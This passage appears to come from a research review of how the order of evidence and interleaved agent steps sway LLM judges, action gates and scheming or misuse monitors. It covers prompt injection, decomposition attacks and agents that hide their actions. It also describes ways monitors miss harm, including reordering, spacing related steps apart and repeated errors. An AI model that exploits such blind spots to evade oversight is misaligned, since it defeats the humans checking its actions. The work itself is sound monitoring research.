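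Zhao and colleagues recovered most of the lost distinctions with a second method. One call rewrites both answers, without citations, as records of their claims, reasoning steps and missing support, and another compares the records. The three judges then chose the more complete answer in 97 to 100% of comparisons, at more than five times the price of a single call. Because the first call has to note any missing support, it may already do much of the judging.

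An order effect can depend on the content being compared. In their study, Claude and DeepSeek showed no position bias on identical plain answers, declaring a tie in all 1,600 comparisons, but they were sensitive to order when one of the answers displayed citations. A test that swaps two copies of the same harmless event would therefore be weak evidence of how sensitive a monitor is to the order of suspicious events.

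### Putting a rubric in several orders

A monitor usually scores one text instead of choosing between two. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that when a judge does this with a rubric, a list describing what each score from 1 to 5 means, the order of the list affects the score. If each description appears equally often in each place, a judge with no position bias should choose each place 20% of the time. On summaries of news articles, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first place 28% of the time, and Gemma-3-27B chose the last place 31% of the time.

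Xu and colleagues compared three ways of spending ten calls per text:

- Balanced: ten orders that put each description in each place exactly twice.
- Random: ten orders drawn at random.
- Fixed: the usual order from 1 to 5, read ten times.

In each case they averaged the ten scores and measured how well the average correlated with human ratings. They used six open-weight judges and two datasets of stories and summaries. This separates the benefit of using different orders from the benefit of reading more times.

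Averaging over balanced orders necessarily cancels a constant preference for a position, but it did not always bring the scores closer to human ratings. The balanced average correlated significantly better with human ratings than the fixed-order average in 8 of the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and never significantly worse. The largest gain in correlation was 0.083, for GPT-OSS-20B on the summaries.

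Xu and colleagues conclude that reordering improves agreement only when a judge has a strong bias, but their results fit this only loosely. Gemma-3-12B gained nothing on the stories despite having one of the strongest biases, and GPT-OSS-120B gained a small but significant 0.018 on the summaries even though it was close to unbiased.

Balanced and random orders performed about equally well, with no statistically significant difference in 10 of the 12 combinations. This is encouraging for monitors because exact balance is usually impossible for a transcript, while random valid orders are easy to draw.

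Most of the benefit came from the first few orders:

| Readings | Share of the gain from ten balanced orders |
|---|---|
| One order, read once | 0% |
| One order, read ten times | 8% |
| Three orders | 70% |
| Five orders | 87% |

Rereading helped so little partly because the judges ran at temperature zero, where they nearly always give the same score for the same text, so almost all the variance comes from the order. The scores of a judge that samples its words at random vary more between runs, and averaging repeated readings could help it more. Qwen3.5-9B, for instance, agreed better with human ratings of the stories at higher temperatures, although its position bias stayed the same. Three orders may also capture far less of the variation in a long transcript than in a rubric, which has only five parts.

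No prompt removed the measured bias, so prompting could not replace reordering. Telling the judge to ignore the order of the descriptions reduced the bias by only 1%, while adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced it by 34%.

The order of the criteria also affected judges that scored several criteria at once. The effect was significant in 58 of 60 tests, and moving a criterion changed its average score by up to 0.8 points out of 5. Correcting the order of the descriptions would not remove this effect. A monitor's prompt can list both descriptions and criteria alongside the transcript, so reordering only the transcript does not remove the effects of their order.

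Individual decisions can change a lot even when correlation changes little. When Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to each question, the top answer differed between the balanced and fixed scores for 15 to 41% of the questions. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, it differed for 21 to 38%. Some of these differences may only be broken ties, because scores read from a single order at temperature zero are mostly whole numbers.

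### Estimating the order effect instead

Instead of cancelling the order effect, a statistician can estimate it and subtract it. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, do this with over 410,000 judgements from 21 language models. In their model, each answer i has a quality score sᵢ for a given judge, and the judge has a constant order effect b. The probability p that the judge prefers answer i to answer j satisfies

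log(p / (1 − p)) = sᵢ − sⱼ + b if i comes first, and sᵢ − sⱼ − b if j comes first.

The left-hand side is the log-odds of preferring i. For the judge that picks the better answer 90% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, the log-odds are 2.20 and 0.41. Half their sum, 1.30, is the difference in quality, and half their difference, 0.90, is the order effect. Without an order effect, this judge would pick the better answer 79% of the time, compared with the 75% given by averaging the two probabilities.

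Averaging still favours the better answer, but it pulls the probability towards one half. It also distorts comparisons among several answers. If A is as far ahead of B as B is ahead of C, the log-odds for A against C should be twice those for A against B, but after averaging they generally aren't. Cai and colleagues therefore estimate the quality scores directly.

In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) use a similar model that also allows ties and estimates the errors of human raters. They prove that the judge's preference on a single pair can be separated from its position bias with verdicts in both orders, but not with verdicts in only one. Their method detected a systematic order effect in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on pairs of summaries shown in both orders.

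They also prove that a forced choice between two answers hides ties. A judge that chooses A 60% of the time may have a preference in every case, or it may see no difference in 80% of cases and choose A in 60% of those guesses and 60% of the remaining cases. A monitor that can only flag or pass a run hides its uncertainty in the same way.

With many pairs, a program can estimate the position bias b even if each pair appears in only one order. Suppose a judge compares A with B, B with C, and C with A, and sees the first-named answer first each time. The three quality differences add up to zero, so the three log-odds add up to 3b.

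These methods depend on each judge's order effect being a single number, but the citation experiments suggest that it can vary with the content. One number would hardly be enough for a transcript, because an interleaving has no first or second answer, and its effect on the score may depend on which events are close together and which come last. An operator could try to predict the score from such features, but would need many readings of many runs to fit a predictive model, and nobody appears to have done this.

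### What carries over to monitors

A verdict can still be wrong after an order effect is removed. After removing the position effect, Cai and colleagues use human comparisons to correct the remaining disagreement with people. Soumik found that four of five judges strongly preferred answers with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose, and swapping the answers barely changed this preference. Similarly, a monitor that trusts an agent because its messages sound professional will probably trust it in every interleaving.

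How disagreement between two readings affects detection depends on how the operator handles it. Suppose a monitor flags 4 of the 10 valid orders of a run in which an agent leaks a secret. If it reads two independently drawn orders, it flags both 16% of the time, passes both 36% of the time, and gives different verdicts 48% of the time. If the operator treats disagreement as a pass, detection falls from 40% with one reading to 16%. If the operator sends disagreements to human review, the leak is either flagged or reviewed 64% of the time, but every harmless run on which the readings disagree must also be reviewed. When the monitor is used as a gate, the operator can instead block the action if the readings disagree.

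The gains measured in these experiments do not carry over to monitors that score concurrent runs. When a judge compares two answers, a preference for the first position helps one answer exactly as much as it hurts the other. A monitor scores a single run without comparing it to another, and two readings do not cover every order of that run.

The texts are also much shorter than many agent transcripts. The inputs in Feng and colleagues' hard set averaged 1,911 tokens, so related passages were never far apart. Experiments on judges that compare short answers therefore provide no evidence about how the distance between related events affects a monitor.

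Finally, the benchmarks have a different balance of cases from agent monitoring. In Soumik's MT-Bench sample, people preferred the first answer 158 times and the second 145 times, and called 97 pairs ties. Overall agreement is a sensible measure for such data, but if one run in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor that passes everything is right 99.9% of the time without detecting any harmful runs. A gain of a few points in agreement on MT-Bench therefore does not predict how many more harmful runs a monitor would detect at a fixed false alarm rate.

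## Experiments on gates shown the same evidence in several orders

A gate, much like a monitor, reads the evidence about a single case and returns a decision, rather than comparing two answers. In the main experiment on gates, reordering the evidence alone could turn a permission into a refusal. Requiring three readings to agree removed nearly all contradictions between separate evaluations, but some models then left more than half of the cases undecided. The experiment measured consistency, not correctness, so evidence on accuracy has to come from other studies.

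### Ninety-eight proposals and seven judges

Bounite and Iklassov took 98 proposed tool calls from τ²-bench, a benchmark for conversational agents. They chose calls with real consequences and did not select them by outcome. For each call they assembled a packet of named fields containing the policy, the conversation and the proposed action. Seven language models acted as judges and answered "allow", "ask" (refer the decision to the user) or "block".

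Each judge read every packet with its fields in a fixed reference order and in ten random orders, except that K2-Horizon-375B read eight random orders and Gemini 3.8 Flash read six. The judges also reread the reference version, which measures rerun noise.

| Judge | Orders read | Proposals with different decisions across orders | Disagreement between two random orders | Proposals with different decisions on rereading |
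|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7 | 7% | 3% | 1 of 98 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11 | 17% | 7% | 0 of 98 |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 9 | 26% | 8% | 4 of 97 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11 | 65% | 26% | 0 of 98 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 11 | 89% | 47% | 2 of 98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 90% | 39% | 0 of 98 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 11 | 91% | 39% | 0 of 98 |

The figures in the third column can rise but not fall as a judge reads more orders, so Gemini 3.8 Flash, which read only seven, looks slightly better than it should. But on those same seven orders, the other judges' decisions still changed with the order on 13 to 85% of proposals.

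Comparing readings in pairs is a fairer way to separate the effect of order from rerun noise. Two readings of an identical packet disagreed in at most 2.8% of pairs, while readings in two random orders disagreed in 3 to 47%, depending on the judge. Order clearly matters for six of the judges. The evidence is weaker for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which disagreed with itself in 3% of pairs with different orders and in 1 of 98 identical pairs.

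When the three most stable judges changed a decision, they always switched between allowing and blocking the action, but for Gemma, Llama and Mistral-Nemo, 82 to 92% of the changes were between "allow" and "ask". Order may thus affect a stable judge rarely but seriously. If monitors behave the same way, a different interleaving could move a score from one end of the scale to the other, not just across a nearby threshold.

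For six of the judges, 71 to 86% of the proposals they did not allow in the reference order got an "allow" in at least one random order. The stable judges refused few proposals, so their shares rest on small numbers: 4 of 5 for Qwen3.8-27B and 6 of 8 for K2-Horizon-375B. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the share was 2 of 6.

### When three readings have to agree

Bounite and Iklassov's gate reads the evidence in several keyed orders and returns a decision only if enough of the readings agree. They tested it on the recorded decisions, since a keyed order looks random to anyone without the key. For each proposal, they drew two separate sets of readings and combined the readings within each set. They counted a contradiction if both sets produced a decision and the two decisions differed, and they averaged over 500 draws.

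Each cell in the table gives the share of contradictions, followed by the share of abstentions. Two of the judges had too few recorded orders for a test of five readings.

| Judge | One reading | Majority of three | All three agree | All five agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3% / none | 2% / 0% | 0% / 5% | not tested |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7% / none | 5% / 0% | 0% / 10% | 0% / 13% |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 8% / none | 4% / 1% | 0% / 11% | not tested |
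| Gemma-3-27B | 26% / none | 17% / 1% | 1% / 38% | 0% / 51% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47% / none | 28% / 10% | 1% / 65% | 0% / 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% / none | 28% / 1% | 1% / 57% | 0% / 75% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 39% / none | 28% / 1% | 2% / 57% | 0% / 80% |

A majority vote over three readings rarely abstains, because it does so only when all three give different answers. It also leaves many contradictions, because voting does not help when the orders are evenly divided between two decisions. But if a judge allows an action in 90% of the orders and blocks it in the rest, voting cuts contradictions from 18% to 5%.

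When the verdicts are evenly divided across orders, a gate that requires all three readings to agree usually abstains, because they agree only a quarter of the time. Two evaluations under this rule contradict each other about 3% of the time.

The abstention rate for three readings depends almost entirely on how often two readings disagree. If three yes-or-no decisions are not all the same, one differs from the other two, so two of the three pairs disagree. The share of abstentions is therefore 1.5 times the share of pairs that disagree. The table fits this well, with disagreement rates of 7%, 26% and 39% matched by abstention rates of 10%, 38% and 57%. The rate for Qwen3.5-9B is a little lower than the rule predicts because that judge sometimes gave all three possible answers to the same proposal. An operator can read each case in two random orders to estimate how many cases a gate, or a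 monitor that either flags or passes a run, would leave undecided with three readings.

More readings make agreement harder to reach. For Qwen3.8-27B, abstentions rise from 10% with three readings to 13% with five, and would reach 17% if all eleven recorded orders had to agree. For Mistral-Nemo-12B, the corresponding rates are 57%, 80% and 91%.

Bounite and Iklassov recommend that the gate treat an abstention as a reason to stop, and either deny the action or send it to a person. A person would have to review 5 to 11% of the proposals with the three stable judges, and 38 to 65% with the other four.

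The researchers also ran the gate live with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, submitting each proposal twice with its evidence in different orders. Without the gate, the judge's two decisions differed for 41 of the 98 proposals. The gate, using three keyed orders, gave the same result both times for all 98, as proved for a deterministic judge. Results from a second set of keys contradicted those from the first on 3 proposals, and the gate abstained 49.5% of the time. Estimates from the recorded decisions had been about 1% contradictions and 57% abstentions.

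### Blocking if any order says block

The 98 proposals were not labeled with correct answers, so none of these figures shows that a gate became safer. Bounite and Iklassov also did not test a rule that blocks an action if any order leads to a block, which is the gate's counterpart of taking the maximum.

Their counts do show how many actions a similar rule would stop. Suppose the gate stops an action if the judge refuses it in any order, counting both "ask" and "block" as refusals. For four of the judges, every proposal whose decision changed between orders was allowed in at least one order. Qwen3.8-27B had 17 such proposals. It refused 5 proposals in the reference order, including 4 of the 17. It allowed the other 13 in the reference order but refused them in another, so the gate would stop 5 + 13 = 18 proposals. The next table gives the same calculation for all four judges.

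| Judge | Refused in the reference order | Refused in at least one order | Refused in every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6 | 11 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5 | 18 | 1 |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 8 | 27 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 41 | 71 | 7 |

The other three judges each refused at least 90 of the 98 proposals in at least one order, so a gate built on any of them would stop nearly everything. With Qwen3.8-27B, the rule would still stop more than three times as many actions as a single reading would. The 13 extra actions could be violations that the judge missed in the reference order, or harmless actions that it wrongly refused in another order. People would have to check each proposal against its policy to find out which.

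For the three stable judges, this rule lets through the same actions as a gate that requires agreement and denies every action on which it abstains, because both allow an action only if every reading allows it. The choice of rule matters for judges whose verdicts vary between "allow" and "ask", because a rule based only on blocks would not detect those disagreements.

### Three tool results in all six orders

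*ChronosAttack* (Vashagh, 2026) measured how the order of tool results affects a model's decisions. Four models chose one of three providers, called A, B and C, for cloud backup in one scenario and for shipping in another. Each scenario had three tool results, for example on reliability, risk and cost. The prompt included instructions to consider all the evidence together and not to treat position as a sign of importance.

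In one test, each model received all three results in a single prompt, as a monitor would. The table shows how often each model chose provider A when the results were in the usual order and when they were in a second order, with ten trials for each.

| Model | Cloud backup | Shipping |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10%, then 60% | 0%, then 20% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100%, then 100% | 60%, then 90% |
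| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0%, then 50% | 0%, then 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0%, then 100% | 0%, then 0% |

With ten trials, a change of 10 or 20 points may be chance, but Claude's complete reversal on cloud backup is too large to be chance. Vashagh used GPT-5.6 Sol to pick the second order, so that model's figures probably overstate the effect of an ordinary reordering.

When the results reached the models one at a time, the same change of order moved different models' choices in opposite directions. Over 30 trials per order, the share of trials in which GPT-5.6 Sol chose A for cloud backup rose from 0 to 83%, while Gemini's share fell from 100 to 7%. An operator therefore can't measure the order effect in one model and use it to correct another. In a separate series of 15 trials, swapping two neighbouring results was enough to raise GPT-5.6 Sol's share from 0 to 93%, and a second swap had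 no further effect.

Vashagh then tested a version of the remedy. The model reads the three results in all six possible orders, so the orders don't need to be sampled. The system accepts a choice only if at least four readings support it, and otherwise abstains. Vashagh repeated this procedure ten times for each model and scenario.

Claude's readings on cloud backup split three to three between A and B in all ten trials, so the system always abstained. Rerun noise can't plausibly explain this. If each reading were a coin toss between the two providers, a trial would split evenly with probability 20/64, and ten trials in a row would do so about once in 110,000 attempts. The answer must have depended on the order in a nearly fixed way, so adding more readings would not settle such a case.

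Gemini chose A for cloud backup in every order. On shipping, the vote gave a different provider in eight trials and abstained in two. DeepSeek returned A in one of ten trials on shipping and never on cloud backup, and GPT-5.6 Sol never returned A in either scenario. Vashagh tracked provider A without claiming it was the right or wrong choice, so these results also measure only consistency.

### One fixed order instead of several

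A gate can also remove the influence of arrival order by reading the evidence once, in a canonical order fixed by its content. This takes a third of the calls that three readings need, but a single reading does not show whether another order would have led to a different decision.

Bounite and Iklassov compared each judge's decision in the reference order with its majority decision across random orders. Excluding ties, the two differed on 2% of proposals for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 3% for Qwen3.8-27B, 6% for K2-Horizon-375B, 16% for Qwen3.5-9B, 20% for Gemma, 26% for Llama and 48% for Mistral-Nemo.

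The last figure suggests that a canonical order can be unrepresentative. If a judge gives only two different answers to a proposal, a randomly chosen order cannot differ from the majority answer more often than two random orders differ from each other. For Mistral-Nemo, two random orders disagreed on 39% of proposals, but the reference order differed from the majority on 48%.

Another of their experiments shows how a canonical order can favour one side. Agent Security Bench tests whether an agent uses a manipulated tool added to its tool list. The benchmark's naming convention happens to put the manipulated tools first in alphabetical order. With Llama-3.1-8B as the agent, the attack succeeded in 48.2% of 400 cases when the list was in alphabetical order and 29.5% when it was reversed. The average across twelve keyed orders was 38.1%. Two other agents showed smaller increases of about 6.5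 points, and the remaining four changed by at most 2.5 points in either direction. For transcripts, a rule that always lists the same agent's steps first could have a similar effect on every run.

The benchmark also shows that individual results can change with order even when the overall rate does not. Two random orderings of the tools gave Gemma-3-27B the same attack success rate, 8.2%, although 7% of the individual results differed. An operator who compares only the number of runs a monitor flags in each order could miss that it flags different runs.

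Vashagh's test includes the same comparison, with 15 trials of a fixed order. Gemini chose A for shipping in all 15, whereas the vote over six orders never chose A. Fixing the order and voting over several orders gave opposite answers, and the test doesn't show which was better. Part of the difference may have another cause, because in the earlier test Gemini chose A in only 6 of 10 trials with the results in the same usual order. Claude never chose A for cloud backup in the fixed order, but half of the six orders led to A, so its consistency in the fixed order is not evidence of a confident decision.

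An operator could use a canonical order for the decision and a second order as a check. This takes two monitor calls and detects some cases where the order changes the verdict.

### Does combining orders improve accuracy?

Paruchuri and colleagues scored such policies against known answers. They audited 18 models, showing each question in six orders and counting the questions on which a model's answer changed at least once. The average was 24% of questions when they reordered images, 26% for ranked documents, 36% for answer options, 41% for passages of evidence and 50% for mixtures of text and images. Even the most stable model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed its answer on 13% of questions.

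These figures include rerun noise, which can be large. On medical questions with retrieved evidence, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 20% of its answers across six orders and 11% across six readings of the same order. Gemini 3 Flash changed 21% and 15%. More than half of the apparent order effect on these questions could therefore be noise, even though the models ran at temperature zero. In the gate experiment, rerun noise was a much smaller part of the total.

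The next table compares four policies. The accuracy figures are averages over 26 combinations of model, dataset and kind of reordering, all of which use one of the two Gemini models.

| Policy | Calls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 1 | 62.9% |
| Two readings, abstain if they differ | 2 | 64.8% of the questions it answers |
| Majority of three | 3 | 64.8% |
| Majority of six | 6 | 64.0% |

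The gains are small, and six readings did slightly worse than three. The policy with two readings answered about 80% of the questions, and its accuracy drops to about 59% if each abstention counts as an error. It is worth using only if someone can handle the questions it leaves unanswered. There was also little to gain, because choosing the best order with hindsight would have given 67.4% accuracy, and choosing the worst would have given 58.0%.

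On most of the text questions, reading the evidence in two orders revealed only 47 to 80% of the cases in which the answer changed among six orders.

Paruchuri and colleagues also compared reordering with rereading, using the same number of calls for each. With passages of evidence, six different orders did as well as six readings of one order, or up to 9 points better. With answer options, rereading did 5 to 11 points better. The steps of a transcript are more like passages of evidence than answer options, but reordering can still do worse than rereading with the same number of calls.

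Asking a model how sure it is does not replace showing it the evidence in a second order. In a test of seven models on medical questions, the share of answers that changed with order exceeded the models' stated doubt by 9 to 62 percentage points. Prompting helped only in some cases. Having Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite the evidence in a standard form before answering reduced changed answers from 30% to 18% on one medical dataset but made no difference on visual mathematics problems.

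The effect of order also depends on how clear the right answer is. When Paruchuri and colleagues reordered descriptions of tools and the request clearly pointed to one tool, the two Gemini models never changed their choice in 200 tests. On a harder set, they changed it in more than half of the tests. Order also mattered most in close cases in the experiments on judges. However, the jumps from "allow" to "block" in the gate experiment show that a change can still be drastic when it happens.

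### Longer inputs and other fields

Most of these inputs had only a few parts. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, tested inputs closer in length to an agent run. They gave models 2,000 short items, such as film reviews, of which 55% belonged to one category and 45% to another, and asked which category was more common. They used only items that two models had classified correctly when shown them one at a time. A model that classified each item correctly only 90% of the time and counted correctly would get the majority wrong about once in a billion attempts.

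The experiment used seven arrangements of the same items, for instance with the majority category at the start, in the middle or at the end. Two of the fifteen models rarely finished within the allowed length. For the other thirteen, accuracy differed between the best and worst arrangement by 40 to 91 percentage points. Picking the best and worst of seven after the fact inflates these gaps. But with 30 runs per arrangement, a model that is right 70% of the time regardless of arrangement would show a gap of roughly 20 points by chance, which is half the smallest gap observed.

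The models generally did best when the majority came first, and more than half did worst when it was in the middle. Their written reasoning suggests that this is because they focused on early items. Chen and colleagues read 222 reasoning traces that ended in a wrong answer, and in 72% of them the model mainly discussed items from the beginning, usually stopping within the first 200. Models mentioned nearly every item when there were 100 or 200, but fewer than 20% of the items when there were 2,000. The traces do not necessarily reflect everything a model computes. Telling three of the models to examine every item, or to count in groups and add up the results, did not consistently help.

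A monitor that reads a long transcript in this way would attend most to whichever agent's steps come first. Orders that hold back one agent at a time would then put different agents' early steps first. Splitting a long run into shorter pieces might help more, but it could separate steps that look harmful only when read together.

Order also affects models' legal decisions. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (2026) reports that reversing the order of two parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11 to 58% of trials, depending on the model. In almost all cases, this was substantially more variation than when the models decided without reading any arguments.

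*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), a study of simulated diagnosis, reordered evidence in ways that partly resemble interleavings. The researchers first shuffled evidence within each clinical stage, which keeps the stages in sequence, and shuffled across stages only when they needed more orders. The final diagnosis differed from the original order's in 29 to 53% of comparisons, depending on the model, though some of these differences may be rerun noise. For all but one of the models, 6 to 21% of final diagnoses differed even when the model had assigned nearly the same probabilities to the possible diseases after reading the same evidence in two orders. A monitor could therefore give two interleavings similar scores midway through a run and different verdicts at the end.

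### Evidence items and interleaved steps

These experiments all reorder items of evidence, and none interleaves the steps of several agents. Order effects in a concurrent agent run could therefore be smaller or larger than in these experiments.

The gate experiment reordered whole fields, so a judge might read the policy before the conversation in one version and after it in another. The turns of the conversation stayed in sequence. When a transcript is shown in several interleavings, the monitor's instructions stay in place and only concurrent steps change order, which may have less effect on how the monitor reads the transcript.

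Moving an agent's step can change what appears to have happened, whereas moving a field in a packet does not. For example, a routine deletion can look like a cover-up if it is moved to right after another agent's warning. None of the measured rates includes errors of this kind.

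## Experiments on monitors that read the same transcript several times

The baseline for judging reordering is to have the monitor reread the transcript in one fixed order. This can reduce only the errors that vary by chance from one reading to the next. In experiments on agent monitors, it helped yes-or-no monitors and small models but did little for strong models that return a graded score. These experiments did not measure the effect of order in interleaved runs.

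### How much a score changes on rereading

*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors for scheming, in which a model deceives people about its actions while pursuing goals they did not give it. The monitors saw the user's messages, the tool calls and the tool outputs, but not the agent's private reasoning. Each monitor ran at temperature 1 and explained its view before giving a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

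One experiment measured rerun noise by having several monitors read sets of 1,000 synthetic transcripts three times. Accuracy changed little between reruns. It differed more between monitors, and the uncertainty from testing on a limited sample of transcripts was also larger than the rerun noise.

Rerun noise hardly affects a comparison of monitors over 1,000 transcripts, but the verdict on a single transcript can still be unstable. Suppose a monitor flags half of 1,000 transcripts on average, and its verdict on 100 of them is a coin toss. The share it flags would have a standard deviation of only 0.5 percentage points across reruns, compared with about 1.6 points across new samples of transcripts. Two reruns would still disagree on about 50 transcripts.

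A second measurement, by Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, also gives only totals. They built about 6,200 transcripts covering two kinds of misuse. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. In a prompt injection, a tool result such as an email contains an instruction that the agent follows as if it came from the user. Most of their monitors scored a transcript repeatedly as it grew, and each score was the mean of five samples at temperature 1.

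In a side experiment, the open-weight model Gemma 4 26B-A4B scored the beginnings of over 500 harmful transcripts twice, with nearly the same set each time. It flagged 65.0% and 65.9% of them under one prompt, and 78.3% and 78.6% under another. These totals are stable, but each score already averages five samples, and individual verdicts may have changed in both directions and cancelled out.

For *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had 16 models rate the severity of failures in 2,904 transcripts of coding agents. It had inserted these failures, such as exposed passwords and unwanted deletions, into real sessions. Larger and newer models varied less when they scored the same transcript again, and the more stable models also tended to be more accurate. Rereading therefore tends to help the more accurate monitors least.

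### Yes-or-no answers and graded scores

Storf and colleagues also compared ways of asking for the verdict. They plotted the detection rate against the false alarm rate and measured the area under this curve up to a false alarm rate of 20%. On their scale, a perfect monitor gets 1 and a random one gets 0.1. In their basic configuration, the results were:

| Answer | Readings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
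| Yes or no | 1 | 0.269 |
| Yes or no | 5, averaged | 0.495 |
| Score from 1 to 10 | 1 | 0.905 |

A yes-or-no monitor has only one false alarm rate. To lower it, an operator would have to ignore some flags at random, which reduces detections in the same proportion. For example, a monitor that flags every harmful transcript and 37% of the harmless ones would get 0.27 on this scale. Averaging five answers gives six possible scores, so the operator can require three, four or five flags. Transcripts on which the monitor's answers vary then get intermediate scores. A score from 1 to 10 can capture this uncertainty directly, with one reading instead of five.

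A yes-or-no monitor that read each run in five orders could therefore be much more accurate than one that read it once, even if order had no effect.

A scale from 1 to 10 can also be too coarse. Pramod and colleagues set a 10% limit on false alarms and took one sample per score from Claude Haiku 4.5. On decomposition attacks, a threshold of 9 flagged about 14% of harmless transcripts. A threshold of 10 flagged none of them but caught only 55% of the harmful ones. The mean of five samples moves in steps of 0.2, so it might have allowed a useful threshold between 9 and 10. GPT-5.6 Luna also gave one sample per score, yet caught 96% of the harmful transcripts within the limit. Pramod and colleagues did not compare five samples with other sample counts, so their results do not show how much the averaging helped or where its benefit levels off.

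### Errors that repeat in every reading

One of the prompts asked how malicious the overall intention of the tasks in a conversation was. With this prompt, Gemma's mean score over five samples was the highest possible for 63% of the harmless prompt injection transcripts. The agent had ignored the injected instruction in these transcripts, but the monitor reacted to the instruction itself. No threshold could bring false alarms below 63%, and more samples would hardly help, because all five had already given these transcripts the same score.

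Changing the question largely solved the problem. When the monitor was asked how malicious the agent's current action was, the area under the whole curve rose from 0.52, close to chance, to 0.985, with the same number of samples per score. Reordering would probably not correct this error either, because the ignored instruction appears in every interleaving.

Technical faults also repeat across readings. With its default settings, Qwen3.6 27B used up its output limit on preliminary reasoning and never gave a score. The program recorded the lowest score each time, and under one prompt the area under the curve fell from 0.967 to 0.500. Pramod and colleagues recommend counting how many different scores a monitor produces. This count fell from 303 to 10, which would have exposed the fault without any labelled transcripts.

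Even an occasional missing score affects the mean. Pramod and colleagues count it as 1, whereas Storf and colleagues count it as 5. If four readings give 9 and the fifth fails, the mean is 7.4 under the first convention and 8.2 under the second, while the maximum is 9 under both.

### One monitor several times, or several monitors

Apollo Research compared repeated scores from one model with scores from different models. For most models, averaging repeated scores barely brought the result closer to the reference severity. Averaging helped mainly with small models such as GPT-5.4 Mini. Even for these, a second call to a different model was better than another call to the same one in almost all cases.

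The reason is that a model tends to misjudge a given transcript in the same direction each time. In one transcript, a user asked an agent only to fix a bug and write tests, but the agent also ran a full production pipeline and made changes that were hard to reverse. In another, an agent saved a website token in a configuration file, although anyone visiting the site could see that token anyway. The severity scores were:

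| Judge | Production pipeline | Public token |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

With a threshold of 6, Gemini 3.1 Pro would flag only the first transcript, GPT-5.5 would flag both, and the two Claude models would flag neither. An operator therefore cannot reuse one monitor's threshold for another.

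How much averaging helps depends on ρ, the correlation between the errors of the readings. If K readings are equally accurate and each pair has the same correlation, their mean keeps a share

ρ + (1 − ρ)/K

of the error variance. Among the Claude models, the correlation reached 0.78. Two judges with that correlation would keep 89% of the variance, compared with 50% for two judges whose errors were unrelated. For one monitor that rereads a text, ρ is the share of the error variance that comes from errors it repeats every time. If this share is 90%, even unlimited rereading removes only a tenth of the variance.

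Verdicts from one monitor on different orders probably fall between these cases. They share the monitor's misjudgements of the content, but not the errors that depend on where events appear. Reordering could therefore work better than rereading but worse than using a second model.

However, mixing models improved only slightly on the best single judge in Apollo Research's tests. That judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference, compared with 0.91 for the best pair and 0.92 for the best group of three. These figures are optimistic because Apollo Research chose the best groups on the same transcripts it used to evaluate them.

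The reference scores also came from several models that were given information about the inserted failures and reviewed one another's work. A mixed group of models may agree with these scores partly because a mixed group produced them. If one model scores everything too low, an operator can recalibrate its scores instead of adding another model. Recalibration does not improve the rank correlation, but mixing models improved it only slightly.

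Pramod and colleagues also cite *Ensemble monitoring for AI control* (2026), in which Koran and colleagues found that three diverse monitors gave 2.4 times as much improvement over a single monitor as three copies of the same monitor did.

A better prompt can also improve accuracy substantially, and it adds few or no calls once the monitor is in use. Storf and colleagues tried 15 prompts with the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, and the best one raised accuracy on their scale by 0.19 over a minimal prompt. Further refinement, and even additional training, brought no significant improvement.

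Longer reasoning gave mixed results. Apollo Research found that it helped small models but made almost no difference to the strongest ones. In tests by Pramod and colleagues, prompting for step-by-step reasoning slightly improved Gemma's accuracy on decomposition attacks but slightly reduced Qwen3.6's, although Qwen3.6 wrote 38 to 113 times as much.

### Related steps that are far apart

Pramod and colleagues separated related steps in single-agent transcripts, much as interleaving would, by inserting harmless requests between the steps of decomposition attacks. Each gap had a 50% chance of an insertion, and Gemma regenerated the agent's steps. The average transcript length rose from 30 to 42 messages.

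At a false alarm limit of 10%, Gemma detected slightly fewer attacks under every prompt. The loss was at least as large for a monitor that saw only the agent's current message as for two monitors that saw the whole conversation so far. The first monitor's detection rate fell from 81% to about 76%, while the other two fell from 98% to about 94% and from 95% to about 93%. Distance cannot affect a monitor that sees one message at a time, so rewriting the transcripts may explain much of the loss. The experiment therefore provides no clear evidence that the added distance made the attacks harder to detect.

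Another setup brought the relevant passages together by having one call quote at least five suspicious passages and a second call score only those quotations. On decomposition attacks, this was as accurate as reading the whole conversation when the monitor was Gemma, but less accurate when it was Qwen3.6.

These transcripts are short compared with many concurrent runs. The monitors also scored them as they grew, so the newest step was always at the end of the text. Scoring every step this way would limit the order effect in a concurrent run, but not remove it. When a monitor reaches b2 in the invented run, it has already seen a1, a2 and b1 in every valid order, but it has seen a3 in only some of them.

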